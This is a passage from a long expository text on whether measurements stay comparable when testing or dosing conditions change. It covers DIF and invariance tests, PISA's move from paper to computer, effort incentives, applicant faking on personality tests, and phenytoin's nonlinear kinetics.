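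These tests compare groups defined in advance, but some protocols vary continuously, such as a time limit that can be anything from 20 to 60 minutes. The analyst may not know at which limit an item's difficulty changes, and trying every dividing line but reporting only the strongest result would exaggerate the evidence. *Score-Based Tests of Differential Item Functioning in the Two-Parameter Model* (Wang, Strobl and colleagues, 2016) extends a method that avoids this problem. "Score" here means the slope of the log-likelihood, not a mark on the test. The analyst first fits one set of item parameters to all pupils. Each pupil then has a score for each parameter, which shows whether raising or lowering it slightly would fit that pupil's answers better. At the best fit, the scores for each parameter add up to zero. The analyst sorts the pupils by time limit and keeps a running total of these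 scores. If the parameter is stable, the total fluctuates around zero. If an item becomes easier once pupils have more than 40 minutes, the scores for its difficulty tend to have one sign below 40 minutes and the opposite sign above, so the total is furthest from zero near 40 minutes. The analyst can thus identify which parameter changed and at what time limit.

Testing each item separately produces many false alarms when there are many protocols. If a researcher treats 20 wordings of a prompt as 20 groups, 40 items have 760 possible shifts in difficulty relative to the first wording. Separate tests at the 5% level would produce about 38 false alarms even if nothing had changed. Penalised methods instead estimate all the shifts together and subtract from the fit a penalty proportional to their total absolute size. In a simple case, a penalty that pulls each estimate towards zero by 0.2 would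 turn an estimated shift of 0.15 into exactly 0 and one of 0.75 into 0.55. The researcher then has a short list of items with nonzero shifts to inspect. This approach works best when most of the true shifts are zero. The penalty makes the remaining shifts look smaller than they are unless the researcher estimates them again without it.

### What matching on total score hides

The Mantel-Haenszel example does not show what happened to the other items. Suppose the test has 40 items that follow the Rasch model, and protocol B makes all of them harder by 0.75. Pupils who score 20 under B answered harder items, so they are about 0.75 more able than pupils who score 20 under A. Their extra ability offsets the extra difficulty, so the two groups have the same success rate on every item, the odds ratio is 1 and no item shows DIF. The offset is exact in the Rasch model because, among pupils with the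 same total score, the chance of success on an item does not depend on ability.

Suppose B makes 20 items harder by 0.75 and leaves the other 20 unchanged. Pupils with the same total under the two protocols then differ in ability by about half of that shift. As a result, the harder items appear harder by only about 0.37, and the unchanged items appear easier by about the same amount. These effects are about 0.9 on the ETS scale, so all 40 items would go in class A and none would be flagged, even though the protocol had a substantial effect on half of the test.

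Some analysts remove flagged items from the total score and match the pupils again. This helps when only a few items have changed, but no items would be flagged in either of these examples. Item response models can miss the same kind of shift, as with the three anchors that all became harder on screen. So can the scalar stage of the factor-analytic sequence, when every intercept falls in proportion to its loading. Random assignment would reveal the shift, and matching the pupils on an earlier examination that everyone took under the same conditions could also reveal it.

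### Mood ratings from Minnesota and Nanjing

Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, applied both approaches to the same data. They asked 540 students in Minnesota and 598 in Nanjing, China, to rate from 1 to 5 how nervous, worried, jittery, tense and distressed they felt. The average total was 11.3 in Minnesota and 9.6 in Nanjing. They wanted to know whether the Chinese students really felt less of this negative mood or the translated adjectives worked differently.

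Whether items appear to behave the same in two groups depends partly on how the analyst sets the scale. When Reise and colleagues set the variance of mood to 1 in each group, most loadings seemed much higher in Minnesota than in Nanjing; for "nervous", they were 0.83 in Minnesota and 0.54 in Nanjing. But mood varied less in Nanjing, so one standard deviation was a smaller difference in mood there. When they instead set the loading of "nervous" to 1 in both groups, the loadings of "worried", "jittery" and "tense" were almost the same in the two places. Only "distressed" differed clearly, with a loading of 1.10 in Minnesota and 1.57 in Nanjing. Both versions fitted the data equally well because they were the same model in different units.

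Requiring all five loadings to be equal in both groups raised the chi-square statistic by 15.2 for four constraints, so Reise and colleagues rejected full metric invariance. The RMSEA improved, but the CFI (which the paper calls a noncentrality index) fell from 0.958 to 0.950. Under the later rule that tolerates a fall of 0.01, all five items would have passed. Once they let the loading for "distressed" differ between groups, the remaining constraints raised the chi-square by only 0.3. They then estimated that average mood was 0.38 of a Minnesota standard deviation lower in Nanjing than in Minnesota, and that its spread was 65% as large.

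For the item response analysis, Reise and colleagues used the *graded response model*, which gives each item one discrimination and four thresholds. The thresholds are the levels of mood at which a person has an even chance of choosing a rating above 1, 2, 3 or 4. This time the thresholds had to be equal across the groups, as well as the discriminations. Only "nervous" and "tense" met this requirement, so they served as anchors, and the other three adjectives could have different parameters in each group. The estimated difference in average mood between the groups was 0.36, very close to the result from factor analysis.

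The agreement between the two averages is weaker evidence than it seems. The software needed a fixed value for the spread of mood in Nanjing, and the researchers took it from the factor analysis, which they acknowledge almost certainly brought the averages closer together. The tests disagreed about "worried" and "jittery" because the factor analysis had compared only loadings, not thresholds. An item can therefore pass one test and fail another that checks different parameters.

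### Partial invariance

Both final models rely on *partial invariance*, in which some items, called anchors, keep the same parameters and define the common scale while the others may change. The changed items can be kept because they still help to distinguish people within a group. Reise and colleagues recommended that most items have equal loadings in a factor analysis, but they required only one unchanged item in the item response analysis and admitted that even two anchors might be less than ideal. With so few anchors, the comparison depends heavily on those items being sound.

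Ignoring the changed items can distort estimated relationships between variables as well as averages. Guenole and Brown (2014), in *The consequences of ignoring measurement invariance for path coefficients*, simulated a six-item scale on which up to three items had half the loading, lower thresholds or both in one of two groups. They then estimated the relationship between the scale's latent variable and another variable. Wrongly treating all the items as equivalent made the estimate for the affected group too high when the scale measured the predictor and too low when it measured the outcome. This bias became serious at lower levels of non-invariance than earlier work had suggested. An analyst can instead give the changed items their own parameters in each group, but this requires knowing which items changed. The researchers knew this in their simulations, but an analyst with real data does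 not.

### Comparing two individuals

Scalar invariance concerns the expected score of a person whose ability is known. A teacher or doctor has the opposite problem, since they know the score and want to infer the ability. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, gives the name *person comparison invariance* to the condition that people with the same total score have the same expected latent parameter, whichever group they belong to:

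E(θ | score, group) = E(θ | score)

This can fail even if every item works perfectly in both groups. The reason is that a score contains error, so the best estimate of a person's ability lies between what the score suggests and the average of the person's group. When scalar invariance holds, the estimate is

E(θ | score, group) = (1 − ω)κ + ωC

Here κ is the group's average ability, and C is the ability that the score would imply if the test had no error. Omega (ω) is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the latent parameter. Suppose two schools have average abilities of 0 and 0.5, and ω is 0.8 in both. If a pupil from each school gets a score for which C = 1, their expected abilities are 0.8 and 0.9. The difference is the same at every score, and it would disappear if the test were perfectly reliable.

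Two protocols can create such a difference even when the people do not differ. If pupils are randomly assigned to protocol A or B, κ is 0 for both groups. But suppose noise in the examination room reduces ω from 0.9 under A to 0.7 under B. A score for which C = 2 then gives an expected ability of 1.8 under A and 1.4 under B. A school that used the same cut-off for both would select less able pupils, on average, from the noisy room. The difference is small near the average score, where C is close to 0. Strict invariance prevents it if both groups have the same average and spread of ability, because their reliabilities are then equal too.

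Sočan finds that the bias is often small. In a reanalysis of a ten-item resilience questionnaire, people with more education had a higher average score than people with less education, and their scores were less reliable (ω = 0.79 compared with 0.84). Among people with the same score, expected resilience differed between the two groups by more than 0.2 standard deviations only at scores of 12 or below out of 40. This calculation assumes that item scores increase linearly with resilience and that measurement error is equally large at every level, which may be inaccurate at the extremes.

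Person comparison invariance is a special case of *predictive invariance*. A test has predictive invariance if people with the same score have the same expected result on some other measure, such as later job performance, regardless of group. In Sočan's version, the score predicts the latent parameter. The psychometrician Roger Millsap proved that measurement invariance and predictive invariance can both hold only under restrictive conditions. In the example of the two schools, pupils with the same score have different expected abilities even though pupils of equal ability have the same expected score. A test that passes every stage of the factor-analytic sequence may therefore still give biased predictions for individuals if the analyst ignores the group or protocol.

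### Whether valid comparison requires invariance

Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue that the averages of two groups can be compared without scalar invariance, which many textbooks treat as a condition for the comparison. They observe that scalar invariance means that the difference between groups is the same on every item once the items are in common units. A drug's average effect is meaningful even if the drug helps some patients more than others. In the same way, they argue, the average difference between two groups over a fixed set of items is meaningful even if the difference is larger on some items than on others.

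Robitzsch and Lüdtke also argue that the usual remedy, partial invariance, can damage the comparison. If boys and girls differ most on one question about self-confidence, the difference may reflect something important about self-confidence rather than a faulty question. Giving that question separate parameters for boys and girls removes it from the comparison and changes what the questionnaire measures. With several countries, partial invariance may compare Poland with Germany on one set of questions and with Austria on another. Researchers also cannot tell from the data which remedy is correct, because assuming a few large shifts and assuming many small ones can lead to different averages. Robitzsch and Lüdtke consider it equally defensible to use the same parameters for everyone, knowing that the model is wrong, and to count the variation between items as an additional source of uncertainty.

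Raykov's direct reply (2024), *Measurement Invariance is Not Sufficient for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*, makes the different point that invariance does not guarantee a valid comparison. Robitzsch and Lüdtke can accept this, since they say that invariance tests cannot normally detect a systematic response style, such as a general tendency to agree. Neither side therefore thinks that passing the tests proves comparability, but they disagree about whether failing them rules it out.

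The tests have been defended in a related dispute about surveys of values in different countries. Christian Welzel and colleagues had argued that researchers should judge a measure by whether it correlates with other national characteristics as theory predicts. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) answer that anyone relying on such correlations already assumes that the measure is comparable across countries, and they give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distort the conclusions. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) reply in *Against the Mainstream* that non-invariance is an arithmetic artefact of differences between group averages on scales with a fixed top and bottom. If almost everyone in one country chooses 5 out of 5, for example, their answers barely vary and the loadings will differ from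 those elsewhere, so the test can fail even if people in every country understood the question in the same way. But the ceiling would still prevent the scale from separating people in that country, so an arithmetical cause does not make their scores comparable with others.

When the protocol changes, Robitzsch and Lüdtke's case is strongest if the set of items will never change. Suppose a move from paper to computer lowers the expected mark on one of five questions by 1 without affecting the other four. A school that will always use these five questions can say, without needing invariance, that the move lowers its pupils' total by 1 mark on average. If the school plans to write new questions, however, it cannot assume an average loss of 0.2 marks on each. The loss will depend on how many of them resemble the affected question, which the school can judge only if it knows why that question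 became harder. Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, criticise the standard factor-analytic tests for not showing why invariance fails, and suggest that this may be one reason researchers rarely use them.

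## What happens to people's estimates when testing conditions change

A new protocol can shift everyone's results by the same amount, make particular items easier or harder, or help some people more than others. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had to work out which of these would happen when it moved its PISA survey from paper to computer in 2015. PISA tests 15-year-olds around the world in science, reading and mathematics every three years, and governments track their country's scores. If a country's scores fell in 2015, the cause could have been weaker pupils or the added difficulty of taking the test on a computer.

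### From paper to computer

The OECD's *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* describes a trial run by 58 national centres, each aiming to test 1,950 pupils in 25 to 30 schools. Within each school, about 23% of the pupils answered old PISA questions on paper, 33% answered the same questions on a computer, and the rest tried new questions. Software assigned pupils to these groups at random, so apart from chance, any difference between the paper and computer groups' success rates on a question is due to the computer.

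The OECD fitted three models to the combined answers. In all of them, the log-odds of success on paper are aθ + d, where d is the item's easiness. The models differ in how they treat the computer:

| Effect of the computer | Log-odds of success on the computer |
|---|---|
| The same on every item | aθ + d − δ |
| Different on each item | aθ + d − δᵢ |
| Different for each pupil | aθ + d + cη |

Here δ is the extra difficulty on the computer, and δᵢ is the extra difficulty of item i. The symbol η stands for a separate ability that matters only on the computer, and c is the item's sensitivity to it.

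The OECD compared the models using several measures of misfit, including the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for every parameter. In science, the AIC fell by 16,739 when each item had its own shift instead of a common one. Adding the computer ability lowered it by another 4,750. That is a large improvement by the usual rules for AIC, but the OECD thought it unimportant because estimates of pupils' ability from the last two models correlated at 0.999. It concluded that the computer changed particular items and that a second ability was unnecessary.

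This conclusion is better supported for items than for pupils. No pupil in the trial answered the old questions both on paper and on a computer, so the model could estimate individual effects only from patterns in the answers of pupils who used a computer. A correlation of 0.999 between two estimates from the same computer answers does not show that a pupil would have done equally well on paper.

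In every subject, the OECD found that most items were comparable between the two modes but some were not. Most of the shifts made items harder on the computer, and some made them easier. The OECD used the items with no detectable shift as anchors to link the 2015 scores to earlier surveys. Item difficulties in the two modes correlated between 0.92 and 0.95, depending on the subject, but Rupp found that such a correlation does not detect a shift common to all items.

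Items may differ partly because people write more when they type. Zehner, Kroehne and colleagues had 836 students answer PISA reading questions on paper, on a computer or both. Students included more information in their written answers on the computer, and the difference was larger on some questions than others.

The OECD gave the affected items separate difficulty values for the computer version, then compared the modes again in 57 national samples. The average remaining gap was no more than 0.03 in log-odds in any subject. Computer users did significantly worse in three samples in science, one in reading and one in mathematics. They did significantly better in one sample in mathematics. The effect of the computer did not differ significantly between girls and boys in any sample. However, the OECD warned that the national samples were too small to detect small or moderate effects.

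The gaps were larger before this adjustment. On average, computer users scored 22 points lower than paper users in Germany, 15 lower in Ireland and 11 lower in Sweden, on a scale with a standard deviation of roughly 100. *Caution Needed in Interpreting PISA 2015 Results*, an article by the Australian campaign group Save Our Schools, gives these figures. Schools Week, an English education newspaper, reported that John Jerrim of University College London analysed the trial's data from the three countries in a paper for a think tank.

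The OECD applied the same item corrections in every country. If taking the test on a computer really lowers German pupils' scores by 11 points more than Swedish pupils', the corrections would leave that difference in place. But the 11 points could easily be chance. A country that met its sample target tested only about 450 pupils on paper and 650 on computers, so the standard error of the gap between its paper and computer scores would be about 6 points, and the standard error of the difference between two countries' gaps would be about 9.

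Testing the same pupils on paper and on computer gives better evidence about individuals. An addition to the 2012 survey in Germany did this for reading. *Construct Equivalence of PISA Reading Comprehension Measured With Paper‐Based and Computer‐Based Assessments* reports that these pupils' reading ability on paper correlated with their reading ability on computer about as strongly as the researchers expected for the two sets of questions. Only a few items changed significantly in difficulty. But the effect of the computer also differed between pupils, which the OECD's preferred model does not allow for.

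### Calculators for pupils with dyscalculia

A calculator should help a great deal with some mathematics questions and not at all with others. *A unified factor-analytic approach to the detection of item and test bias* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2016) looked for this pattern in the results of about 70,000 people on a 34-item statewide mathematics test. About 8% had diagnosed dyscalculia, which makes it unusually hard to grasp numbers and do arithmetic, and the state let them use any calculator. They averaged 13.4 correct answers, compared with 22.9 for everyone else.

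For each item, Lee and colleagues estimated the difference in success rate between people with calculators and people without them at the same level of mathematical achievement. The two largest differences were on items that a calculator can solve directly. Calculator users did 18 percentage points better on an item that asked which whole numbers √14 lies between, and 15 points better on one that asked for the value of 11 × 2 + √25. On the other 32 items, the difference was no more than 5 points in either direction.

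Lee and colleagues analysed the test by topic and found that the ten number sense items favoured calculator users by just over 0.4 of a mark in total, while the seven statistics items disadvantaged them by nearly 0.2 of a mark. Over the whole test, the item effects added up to an advantage of about 0.2 of a mark for calculator users. Giving seven suspect items separate parameters for the two groups moved the calculator users' estimated average only from −1.36 to −1.32 standard deviations.

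However, these figures do not measure how much calculators helped overall. Lee and colleagues put the two groups on one scale by choosing the shift that brought the difficulties of all 34 items into the closest agreement. Any help that calculators gave equally on every item therefore appears as higher ability, and the net effect is almost certain to be close to zero.

It may also have made unaffected statistics items look harder. Lee and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people with dyscalculia may have particular trouble with ideas such as probability and the median. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the people with calculators were also the people with dyscalculia. A trial that gave calculators to a random half of the pupils with dyscalculia would separate the effect of the calculator from that of dyscalculia.

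The calculator also changed what one item measured. The item 11 × 2 + √25 had a loading of 0.72 for people without calculators and 0.54 for people with them, so a correct answer was weaker evidence of achievement for someone who had a calculator.

### Time limits and the choice of speed

A time limit forces people to choose between working carefully and reaching more questions. *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) presents a framework that models answers and response times separately and then links them. In this framework, each person has their own curve relating ability to speed, and their ability falls as they work faster. A test measures only their *effective ability*, which is their ability at the speed they chose.

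His model for the time T that a person spends on an item is

ln T = β − τ + e

where β is the amount of work the item requires, τ is the person's speed and e is random variation. Suppose a pupil normally spends 60 seconds on a question. If she raises her speed τ by 0.29, she will spend about 45 seconds on it.

In an invented example, a pupil has 30 minutes for 40 questions, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. At 60 seconds per question, her effective ability is 1.5 but she reaches only 30 questions, so she can expect 24.5 correct answers. At 45 seconds per question, she reaches all 40, but her effective ability falls to 0.5 and she can expect 24.9. Her expected total is nearly the same at either pace, but if the analyst ignores the questions she did not reach, her estimated ability will be about 1.5 at the slower pace and 0.5 at the faster one.

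Without a time limit, she would work at the slower speed and could expect 32.7 correct answers. Suppose a classmate has the same ability of 1.5 at 60 seconds per question, but his falls only to 1.3 at 45 seconds. The two pupils would have equal expected scores on an untimed test, but with the 30-minute limit he can expect 31.4 correct answers and she can expect about 25.

To predict how a person will do under another time limit, an analyst needs to know how that person's accuracy changes with speed, which requires observing the person at more than one speed. The correlation between speed and ability across people is not enough. The fastest pupils in a class may also be the most accurate, even though every one of them would make more mistakes by hurrying.

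Van der Linden's model, which analyses responses and response times together, ordinarily assumes that people keep the same speed and ability throughout a test. A pupil who notices the clock and rushes the last ten questions violates this assumption. Mutak (2024) addresses this problem in *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* and calls the model one of the most widely used of its kind.

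Test designers can avoid part of the difficulty by defining ability as what someone can do at the speed the test requires. A 30-minute test then doesn't have to predict performance at any other speed. This definition suits a job that has to be done quickly, but it doesn't help a university that wants to know how well an applicant thinks without a time limit.

### Paying pupils to try

Pupils may also choose how hard to try. PISA scores have no consequences for pupils, so a low score could reflect low effort. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2017), Gneezy, List and colleagues tested this with 447 pupils in two American high schools and 280 in three Shanghai schools. They gave everyone 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from earlier PISA surveys.

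Just before the test, the experimenters gave each American pupil in the incentive group an envelope of 25 one-dollar bills. They told the pupils that the money was theirs, but that they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. The incentive group in Shanghai got a similar offer in Chinese currency. None of the pupils knew about the money beforehand, so it could affect only their effort during the test. In most of the schools the experimenters randomly assigned whole classes, and in one American school they randomly assigned individual pupils.

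Financial incentives raised American students' scores by about 1.4 to 1.6 questions, or 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations. In Shanghai, the estimated gain was about 0.2 questions and was not statistically significant. The difference between the two countries' gains was significant (p = 0.011). The small effect in Shanghai does not seem to be due to a lack of room for improvement, since the highest-performing school there had the largest gain. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) reported the same contrast in the journal version of the study, which covered four Shanghai schools.

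The American pupils had apparently been giving up. Without the money, many left questions blank in the second half of the test. The incentive raised the share of questions they attempted in that half by about 10 percentage points and the accuracy of their answers by about 4 points, so they were not merely guessing more. Their success rate rose by about 3 points in the first half and 8 in the second. A comparison of items would therefore make the later questions seem easier with the incentive, although the questions were identical.

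The gains also varied among American pupils. Gneezy and colleagues predicted each pupil's score from earlier exam results and background information. The incentive helped most when the predicted score was close to the national average of about 14. It had little effect on the scores of pupils predicted to score far below that, who attempted more questions but probably could not solve them. American boys gained an estimated 1.8 questions and girls 1.0. Adding the same number to every pupil's unpaid score would therefore predict their paid scores poorly.

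Gneezy and colleagues calculated that the same increase in effort would raise the American average on the PISA mathematics scale by 22 to 24 points. That would have moved the United States from 36th place to about 19th in the 2012 ranking. The calculation leaves other countries' scores unchanged, but pupils in many of those countries might also do better if paid. The American schools were also not a representative sample.

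Andreas Schleicher, a PISA official at the OECD, told The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, that he disagreed that testing without payment distorts international comparisons. The experiment does show that effort can distort a comparison between these groups of American and Shanghai pupils. Finding out how much it distorts the whole ranking would require similar experiments in the other countries.

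### Personality tests for job applicants

People can try harder on an ability test but can't usually pretend to know an answer, whereas on a personality questionnaire they can choose the answer they think an employer wants. *Comparing Job Applicants to Non-applicants Using an Item-level Bifactor Model* (Anglim, Morse and colleagues, 2017) compared 1,613 people who completed the HEXACO Personality Inventory while applying for jobs with 1,613 who completed it for confidential research. The two groups had similar distributions of age and sex. The inventory has 200 items covering six broad traits.

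| Trait | Applicants minus non-applicants, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.06 |
| Honesty-humility | 0.86 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.77 |
| Extraversion | 0.73 |
| Openness | 0.09 |
| Emotionality | −0.14 |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average applicant scored higher on agreeableness than about 83% of non-applicants. Other questionnaires have shown smaller differences. Anglim and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Birkeland and others in which applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness but only 0.16 higher on agreeableness.

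Applicants might really be more agreeable than other people, since they were not randomly assigned to apply for jobs. To check, Anglim and colleagues compared 260 applicants and 347 non-applicants who later completed another questionnaire on the same six traits, purely for research and typically at least a year after the first. In this smaller sample, the average gap across the four most affected traits fell from 0.81 standard deviations to 0.15 at the follow-up, so most of the original difference came from the job application. On agreeableness, however, a gap of 0.36 remained, which Anglim and colleagues found harder to explain.

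The questionnaire nevertheless nearly passed the scalar stage of the factor-analytic sequence. Requiring equal loadings and intercepts in the two groups made the fit only slightly worse, with drops of around 0.01 in the comparative fit index. But in the model, a rise across all of a trait's items appears as a rise in the trait itself, so an applicant's estimated honesty may still overstate how honest that person is outside the application.

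The shifts were larger on items with more flattering answers. Anglim and colleagues then added a general factor to the model to capture the tendency to give such answers, and applicants scored 1.31 standard deviations higher on it. Adding the factor reduced the average gap on the four affected traits from 0.88 to 0.30 standard deviations, so such a model can correct much of the average difference, but not all of it.

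Correcting for the average distortion is also not enough if people distort their answers by different amounts. Anglim and colleagues used the follow-up results to predict each person's original scores, and counted someone as faking if their original scores on at least two of the four affected traits were more than one standard deviation higher than predicted. By this rule, 30% of applicants and 3.5% of non-applicants had faked. With a stricter threshold of 1.5 standard deviations, the shares were 13.5% and 0.6%. The percentages depend heavily on an arbitrary cut-off, but applicants were far more likely than non-applicants to exceed it at both thresholds. An employer who ranks applicants by their scores may therefore favour those who exaggerated most.

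The comparison also failed the test of strict invariance, because model fit became much worse when the residual variances had to be equal. Sočan showed that when strict invariance fails, people with equal scores may not have equal expected levels of the trait.

Other studies found that the items worked differently. Yang (2006) compared applicants with incumbents, who already had jobs, on the Global Personality Inventory. Applicants averaged higher on all five broad traits, but scalar invariance failed for emotional stability, conscientiousness and extraversion because the intercepts differed between the groups.

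*Do Applicants and Incumbents Respond to Personality Item Similarly?* (2011) compared 1,509 applicants with 1,568 incumbents on 90 items from the 16 Personality Questionnaire Select. It used an ideal-point model, which assumes that people are most likely to agree with a statement that matches their own level of a trait and less likely to agree if they are well above or below it. Someone extremely sociable might reject "I quite enjoy parties" as too weak. The researchers expected this drop at high trait levels to be smaller among applicants. They found differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that applicants and incumbents with the same trait level responded differently, on 50 of the 90 items, but only 11 differed in the expected way.

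These results do not directly contradict the near-invariance that Anglim and colleagues found. The studies used different questionnaires and models, and a test of individual items on 3,000 people can detect changes that barely affect the fit of a whole questionnaire. Incumbents have also already passed selection, so their personalities may really differ from those of applicants. To find out how a particular person's answers change, researchers would need to test the same people with and without a job at stake, as the follow-up by Anglim and colleagues did for a small part of their sample.

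## When a patient's drug parameters stay the same at another dose

Doctors often change a patient's dose, so pharmacologists can observe the same person under two protocols more easily than most psychometricians can. Clearance also has a physical scale, fixed by the dose in milligrams and the concentration in milligrams per litre, whereas the scale for ability is arbitrary.

When a patient takes a drug by mouth, some fraction F of the dose reaches the bloodstream. A patient who absorbs half of each dose has the same average concentration as one who absorbs all of it but clears the drug twice as fast, so analysts can estimate only the *apparent clearance*, CL/F, from oral doses. They can estimate CL itself from an intravenous dose, because all of it enters the blood and F is 1.

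### The population model

Patients on the same dosing regimen have different concentrations. Pharmacometricians, who build mathematical models of how drugs behave in the body, assume that this is because each patient has their own set of parameters, as Goutelle et al. (2022) explain. They analyse the data from all patients together, usually with the model

P_i = θ · exp(η_i)

Here P_i is patient i's value of some parameter, such as clearance, and θ is the typical value in the population. The term η_i is the patient's departure from θ on a logarithmic scale, and it usually follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0. The exponential keeps clearance positive. If θ is 5 litres an hour and η has a standard deviation of 0.3, about two-thirds of patients have a clearance between 3.7 and 6.7 litres an hour.

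Each patient also has a *volume of distribution*, V, which is the amount of drug in the body divided by its concentration in the blood. It need not match any real volume. In *Population pharmacokinetics of cabazitaxel in patients with advanced solid tumors*, Ferron, Dai and Semiond (2013) estimated a typical volume of 4,870 litres for this chemotherapy drug. The volume is so large because most of the drug leaves the blood for other tissues.

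Patients' known characteristics can explain part of η. Ferron and colleagues found that larger patients cleared cabazitaxel faster, with a typical clearance of 48.5 litres an hour at a body surface area of 1.84 square metres. The remaining differences have to be estimated from each patient's own blood samples. When a patient has few samples, the estimate shrinks towards the population value.

### When concentration is proportional to dose

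A drug has *linear* kinetics if the body removes it at a rate of CL × C, where C is its concentration. In the simplest model, an injection of dose D spreads at once through the volume V, and after t hours the concentration is

C(t) = (D / V) · e^(−(CL / V)t)

The concentration is proportional to the dose, so doubling the dose doubles the concentration at every moment. For a patient with a clearance of 5 litres an hour and a volume of 50 litres, an injection of 100 milligrams gives 2 milligrams per litre at first and 0.60 after 12 hours. A second identical injection then adds another 2, giving 2.60. Each dose follows the same curve whether or not the other is present, so a doctor can predict any schedule by adding the curves.

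The total exposure from one dose is the area under the concentration curve, or AUC, and equals the dose divided by clearance (D / CL). For this patient, it is 20 milligram-hours per litre after 100 milligrams and 40 after 200. With repeated doses, the average concentration settles at the dosing rate divided by clearance, which is 1.67 milligrams per litre with 100 milligrams every 12 hours and 2.5 with the same dose every 8 hours. One measurement of clearance is enough to predict all these results, provided that the kinetics are linear and the patient does not change.

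### Testing for dose proportionality

Smith, Vandenhende and colleagues (2000), in *Confidence Interval Criteria for Assessment of Dose Proportionality*, test the first of these conditions by fitting a power model:

ln(AUC) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(dose)

If the slope β₁ is 1, doubling the dose doubles the AUC and clearance is constant. If β₁ is 0.9, doubling the dose raises the AUC by only 87%.

Because the estimated slope contains error, Smith and colleagues adapt a rule that regulators use to decide whether two versions of a drug are equivalent. They divide the AUC per milligram at the highest dose by the AUC per milligram at the lowest, and require this ratio to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. If r is the highest dose divided by the lowest, the whole 90% confidence interval for the slope must then lie between

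1 + ln(0.8) / ln(r) and 1 + ln(1.25) / ln(r)

These limits are 0.903 and 1.097 for a tenfold range of doses, and 0.797 and 1.203 for a threefold range. The wider range needs stricter limits because a small departure from proportionality grows with every doubling of the dose.

Smith and colleagues applied the rule to LY333013, an experimental anti-inflammatory drug that eight healthy volunteers took in doses from 25 to 250 milligrams. For the peak concentration, the interval for the slope was 0.68 to 0.84, entirely outside the limits. Ten times the dose produced a typical peak only 5.8 times as high. For the AUC, the interval was 0.815 to 1.0005, only partly inside the limits, so the result was inconclusive for the tenfold range. The same AUC data would have established proportionality for dose ranges up to 3.3-fold. The two results can differ even if clearance is constant, because the peak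 also depends on how quickly the body absorbs the drug.

Some researchers use a weaker rule. In *VTX-PID as a novel recombinant immunoglobulin G–degrading enzyme*, dose proportionality counts as "not rejected" if the 95% interval for the slope includes 1. The AUC of LY333013 would have passed this test. Smaller studies pass more easily because their intervals are wider.

Even a precisely estimated average slope of 1 would not show that each person's clearance is constant, since clearance could fall with dose in some people and rise in others. Smith and colleagues give a version of the model in which each subject has their own slope, but they used a common slope for LY333013. Only six volunteers had taken two different doses, so the data contained very little information about individual differences.

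### Phenytoin

The liver can remove phenytoin, a drug for epilepsy, only up to a certain rate. Its kinetics approximately follow the Michaelis-Menten equation:

Rate of removal = Vmax · C / (Km + C)

Vmax is the most that the patient's body can remove per day, and Km is the concentration at which it removes half that amount. Once the concentration has settled, the body removes the drug as fast as the patient takes it. Writing R for the daily dose and assuming complete absorption, this gives

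C = Km · R / (Vmax − R)

Teaching notes from Mustansiriyah University (2025) give average values of 500 milligrams a day for Vmax and 4 milligrams per litre for Km. The table shows what happens to a patient with these values and what a doctor would predict from the clearance measured at 300 milligrams.

| Daily dose (mg) | Settled concentration (mg/L) | Apparent clearance (L/day) | Prediction from the first clearance (mg/L) |
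|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 50 | 6 |
| 400 | 16 | 25 | 8 |
| 450 | 36 | 12.5 | 9 |

The target range for phenytoin is 10 to 20 milligrams per litre, according to Tanaka, Kasai and colleagues (2012), in *Population pharmacokinetics of phenytoin after intravenous administration of fosphenytoin sodium*. A doctor who aimed for 15 and assumed a constant clearance of 50 litres a day would prescribe 750 milligrams a day. This dose exceeds Vmax, so the concentration would keep rising for as long as the patient took the drug. MDedge, a medical news publisher, warns that even an increase from 300 to 400 milligrams a day can be toxic, and that the risk is greater the higher the patient's phenytoin level already is.

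The doctor can do better by measuring the concentration at two doses. The equation for the settled concentration rearranges to

R = Vmax − Km · (R / C)

where R / C is the apparent clearance. The first two rows of the table then give

300 = Vmax − 50 · Km

400 = Vmax − 25 · Km

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 100 = 25 · Km, so Km is 4 and Vmax is 500. A worked answer to a dosing problem in LabMed uses the same method. From Km and Vmax, the doctor can predict that a dose of 450 milligrams will give a concentration of 36 milligrams per litre, well above the target range.

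Clearance equals Vmax / (Km + C), where C is the drug concentration, so a clearance measured at one concentration describes the patient only at that concentration. Vmax and Km do not depend on C, so they transfer to the new dose. An estimate can therefore fail under a new protocol even though the patient has not changed, because the analyst chose a quantity that depends on the protocol.

However, the two measurements do not show that the Michaelis-Menten equation is right, because any suitable equation with two unknowns will pass through two points. For example, a power curve through 6 milligrams per litre at 300 milligrams and 16 at 400 predicts only 24 at 450, while the Michaelis-Menten equation predicts 36. Pharmacologists prefer the second prediction because they know the liver's enzymes become saturated. Only a measurement at a third dose would test that choice.

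In *Individualization of phenytoin dosage regimens*, Ludden, Allen and colleagues (1977) carried out such a test with 12 patients. They estimated each patient's Vmax and Km from the settled concentrations at two doses, used them to choose a new dose, and measured the concentration again after three to eight weeks. The average difference between observed and predicted concentrations was 0.04 milligrams per litre, but individual differences were as large as 3.2 in either direction. The method was nearly unbiased, but it left appreciable uncertainty about a particular patient, given a target range 10 milligrams per litre wide.

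Ludden and colleagues also concluded that their method was better than a published dosing chart. This comparison is weaker because they judged the chart against concentrations calculated from the fitted Vmax and Km, not against new measurements. Under the chart, one patient would have received more phenytoin than his estimated Vmax.

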